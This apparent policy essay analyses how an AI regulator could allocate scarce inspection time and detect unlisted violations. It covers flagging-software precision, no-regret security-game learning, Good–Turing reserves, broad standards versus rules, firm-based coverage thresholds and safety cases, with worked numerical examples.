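Software can flag suspicious records quickly, but people usually have to decide whether a flagged record shows a violation. Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, the software's precision, especially its false alarm rate, matters as much as how many violations it detects.

Suppose software screens 2,000 records a year, 40 of which contain violations, and the regulator's staff can review 100 flagged records. If the software flags more than 100, the staff review a random 100 of those flagged.

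| | Cautious software | Sensitive software |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Compliant records flagged | 59 of 1,960 (3%) | 294 of 1,960 (15%) |
| Total flagged | 83 | 330 |
| Violations confirmed by reviewers | 24 | 11 |

The sensitive software detects 50 percent more violations than the cautious software but leads to fewer than half as many findings. It would do better only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 6 percent of compliant records, or if it could rank its flags well enough for reviewers to start with those most likely to be real violations.

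New kinds of violation make this harder because developers of the software can't measure how often it wrongly flags conduct nobody has seen before, and because reviewers need longer to judge unfamiliar cases. The AI Office could borrow reviewers for some of these cases, for example from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA already supports the Commission department that contains the Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe.

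### What a regulator can learn about unknown opponents

A regulator that doesn't know what developers will try next could adjust its plan after each round of inspections. In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) prove how well such learning can work in security games, where a defender protects some of n targets and an attacker chooses one. These games resemble the audit games described earlier. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service use algorithms for games of this kind.

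Here the game repeats, and each round can bring a different attacker. Each attacker belongs to one of k types, which differ in what they want. The defender knows all k types but not which will come next, and the order may be the worst possible for the defender.

The measure of success is regret, the difference between what the defender would have achieved with the best single plan, chosen with full knowledge of the attackers that came, and what it actually achieved. If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, its total regret over T rounds grows no faster than

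√(T n² k log(nk)).

Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, however unfavourable the order of attackers. The next table shows how many rounds the bound on this average takes to fall to 0.1 when payoffs range from −1 to 1. The numbers were calculated with the formula's unstated constant set to 1, so only the comparison between rows is reliable.

| Targets (n) | Attacker types (k) | Rounds needed |
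|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3,200 |
| 12 | 5 | 295,000 |
| 12 | 10 | 689,000 |
| 24 | 5 | 1,379,000 |

If a regulator made a new plan every week, even 3,200 rounds would take about 62 years. Doubling the number of types a little more than doubles the time, and doubling the number of targets more than quadruples it. These are worst-case bounds, and a regulator facing ordinary developers would probably learn much faster. But it would have more to learn each time it added a provision to its list.

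Regulators usually see which provision a developer broke without learning everything about its motives. In that case, the bound on total regret is T^(2/3) × nk × log^(1/3)(nk), and with three targets and two types the number of rounds rises from 3,200 to about 387,000. One practical advantage of the algorithm for this case is that the defender only needs to be able to check one target at a time.

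The guarantee disappears if attackers can be of any type. Balcan and colleagues prove this using an example with three targets, one of which does no harm if attacked. The defender divides its protection between the two harmful targets, giving one a share p and the other 1 − p. The first attacker chooses the harmless target only if p lies in the correct half of the range from 0 to 1. The next attacker does so only if p lies in the correct half of that half, and so on.

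A coin toss decides which half is correct each time, so the defender guesses wrong half the time and never improves. After ten rounds, the safe range is less than a thousandth of its original width. Any value in that range would also have worked in every earlier round, so the best plan in hindsight has no losses. Each new attacker is of a type the defender hasn't met, and past rounds don't help the defender predict what it will do.

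A later paper, *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026), reduces the computation needed for this learning by not storing a huge list of possible plans, but its method still requires a known set of attacker types. In the worst case, each additional type multiplies the computing time by at least the number of targets.

Two other assumptions fit AI developers poorly. Attackers in these models respond only to the current round, but a developer might behave well for a year to convince the regulator that a provision is safe to ignore. Regret compares the regulator's results with those of the best single plan for the whole period, and even that plan may be bad when technology changes quickly.

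### Setting aside time for the unlisted

A regulator can estimate how often unknown violations will turn up, even though it can't list them. One way is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It divides the number of findings whose kind has appeared exactly once by the total number of findings.

Suppose inspectors have made 40 findings, and 10 of them are of a kind seen only once. Each of those 10 would have looked new to someone who had seen only the other 39, so the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about 10/40, or 25 percent.

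If finding a new kind of violation takes as long as finding a familiar one, the estimate suggests reserving a quarter of inspection time for new kinds. The AI Office's safety unit has an estimated 836 person-weeks a year, so it would reserve 209. If a new kind takes twice as long because nobody has designed a check for it, the share rises to 40 percent, or 334 person-weeks.

Forty findings are too few for a precise estimate. If five other kinds of violation had each appeared exactly twice, the usual approximation would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 45 percent. The estimate also depends on how inspectors group their findings. If they treated a skipped hacking test and a skipped biology test as the same kind, there might be only four unique findings, and the estimate would fall to 10 percent. Inspectors should therefore define the categories before counting.

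The estimate also assumes that each finding is an independent draw from an unchanging mix of violations. Strategic developers break this assumption because they have reason to abandon any kind of violation that inspectors have already found. If developers replaced half of the familiar violations in the example with new ones, the chance that the next violation was new would be about 63 percent instead of 25 percent.

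What inspectors look for also affects the estimate. If they check only listed provisions, unlisted violations rarely enter the count, so the estimate may be low just because nobody looked for them. Che and colleagues describe the same blind spot at sites that inspectors stop watching. Inspectors who deliberately look for novel violations will find many unique cases, which pushes the estimate too high. So the estimate can help a regulator choose a starting figure for the reserve, but it isn't a forecast, and it doesn't measure how harmful the new violations will be.

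A regulator also needs random checks of listed provisions to learn, but they can't replace this reserve. Inspectors should use the reserved time to examine an activity instead of a provision. For example, they could spend two weeks with the team that runs hacking tests, reading its records of near misses and asking staff what they worry about. Even in quiet months, they shouldn't spend the reserved time on routine checks. If an urgent case such as the July break-ins used up the whole reserve, the regulator would have to replenish it from the next quarter's budget.

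### Broad standards or detailed rules

Finding an unlisted harm is of limited use if the regulator has no legal basis to act on it. A broad standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care that models can't harm outsiders during tests, would cover conduct that nobody anticipated. A detailed rule, such as a ban on connecting certain test machines to the internet, is easier to check but covers only the conduct it describes.

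Suppose inspections detect and prove 60 percent of violations of detailed rules but only 30 percent of violations of a broad standard, because the standard leaves more room for argument. If a quarter of harmful conduct falls outside the detailed rules, those rules alone would catch 45 percent of all harmful conduct, and the standard alone would catch 30 percent. Using the detailed rules where they apply and the standard for everything else would catch about 53 percent.

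That calculation understates the case for the standard because developers choose what to do. With rules alone, a developer could choose unlisted conduct and face no risk. If the standard also applied, an inspection probability of 50 percent would deter a developer that stood to gain €15 million from the conduct and lose €100 million if detected.

The EU already combines the two in Article 55 and the Code of Practice. But according to LawAI, the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. If inspectors check only the Code's measures, the breadth of Article 55 will do little to deter conduct the Code leaves out.

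The main objection to a standard is that it gives developers too little notice. A company can't easily comply with a duty whose meaning an official announces after the event, and officials can apply a vague duty strictly to one company and leniently to another. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and treats this as a source of instability. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* warns that frustration with case-by-case enforcement doesn't automatically justify broad rules made in advance.

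Redesign becomes more profitable if a regulator responds to the lack of notice by issuing a public warning the first time it finds a new kind of violation and fining only later ones. In the earlier example, if the developer faced no sanction when the regulator first recognised each new version, it would keep redesigning until the monthly chance of recognition reached 20 percent instead of 10, and a first violation would always be profitable. The regulator should therefore waive the fine only when a careful developer couldn't have foreseen the problem, and perhaps only when the developer reported it.

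Regulators could also keep the rules precise but update them often. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates several regulatory systems, including this one. Some of the simulated regulators apply fixed rules, either vague or precise, while an adaptive regulator changes its threshold and audit rate when harm rises or when firms' results cluster near the limit. With frequent updates, developers would know more clearly what the law requires than they would under a vague standard, but keeping an inspection plan current would take more work.

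### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Even a good standard doesn't bind a developer that the law doesn't cover. Under many laws, whether a model is covered depends on the amount of computation used to train it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this measure is becoming less useful.

Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It did better than many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold proposed in SB 1047, a vetoed California bill. Models of this type also improve when they use more computing power on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold will start to cover models that are no longer at the frontier, which could distract a small regulator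 from the ones that are.

The amount of training computation is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate artificial training data for it. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the law counts the operations used to generate the data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. They expect some companies to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators to spend time investigating whether those models really are below it.

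One paper proposes regulating companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. The rules could then cover everything those companies do, including how they handle secret research findings and guard against sabotage by their own staff. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that developers may update a model's weights almost weekly, while the company remains the same. Ball also co-wrote the first paper, so the two don't provide independent support for the idea.

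The July incidents support it. If the law had covered OpenAI as a company, it would have mattered much less that the model with the broadest role was for internal use only.

A spending threshold can miss a company that builds a dangerous model on a small budget, particularly if the company discovers a cheaper method. It could also subject a company that spends $1.1 billion to inspections while exempting a rival that spends $0.9 billion on an equally capable model. Affiliated companies might split their spending to stay below the threshold, so the law would have to count their spending together. Independent evaluators would probably fall below any such threshold, which is a reason to hold developers responsible for how outsiders test their models.

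A regulator could also have the power to designate a low-spending company whose model proves unusually capable. The company would need notice and time to comply, and the duties wouldn't apply during that time. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules based on models or uses but rely on them less.

Covering everything a company does also takes more staff. Adding 20 provisions at each of twelve developers, at the average of 6.5 person-weeks per provision assumed earlier, would increase the annual workload from 3,120 to 4,680 person-weeks. The AI Office's safety unit could then do about 18 percent of that work instead of 27 percent.

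### Making developers argue that they have thought of everything

A regulator could also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. An inspector checks whether the developer's argument holds, rather than whether the developer did what a list requires.

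Requiring a safety case moves much of the work of finding unlisted dangers to the developer, which knows its systems best. A safety case for a hacking test would have to explain why the model couldn't harm anyone outside the test. Even if no provision mentioned test environments, an inspector could then ask what would happen if the model's isolation failed, and whether the developer had tested that.

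But a developer's strongest incentive is to produce an argument that the regulator will accept. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer in a hurry to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

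Even a careful safety case can be weaker than it looks. If it depends on 30 independent claims, each 98 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 55 percent. That figure doesn't include dangers the developer left out. Reviewers also have to understand the whole argument, which may take longer than checking a list, and they may disagree about whether it is convincing. Similar developers could then get different decisions without knowing in advance what would satisfy the regulator.

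Publishing anonymised examples of arguments that the regulator accepted and rejected would help developers understand what it expects and make its decisions more consistent. However, developers could also copy the accepted arguments. Inspectors could guard against this by using some of their reserved time to look for dangers that a safety case omits. If they found a serious one, the developer would have to revise the case before continuing the activity, even if it had broken no detailed rule.
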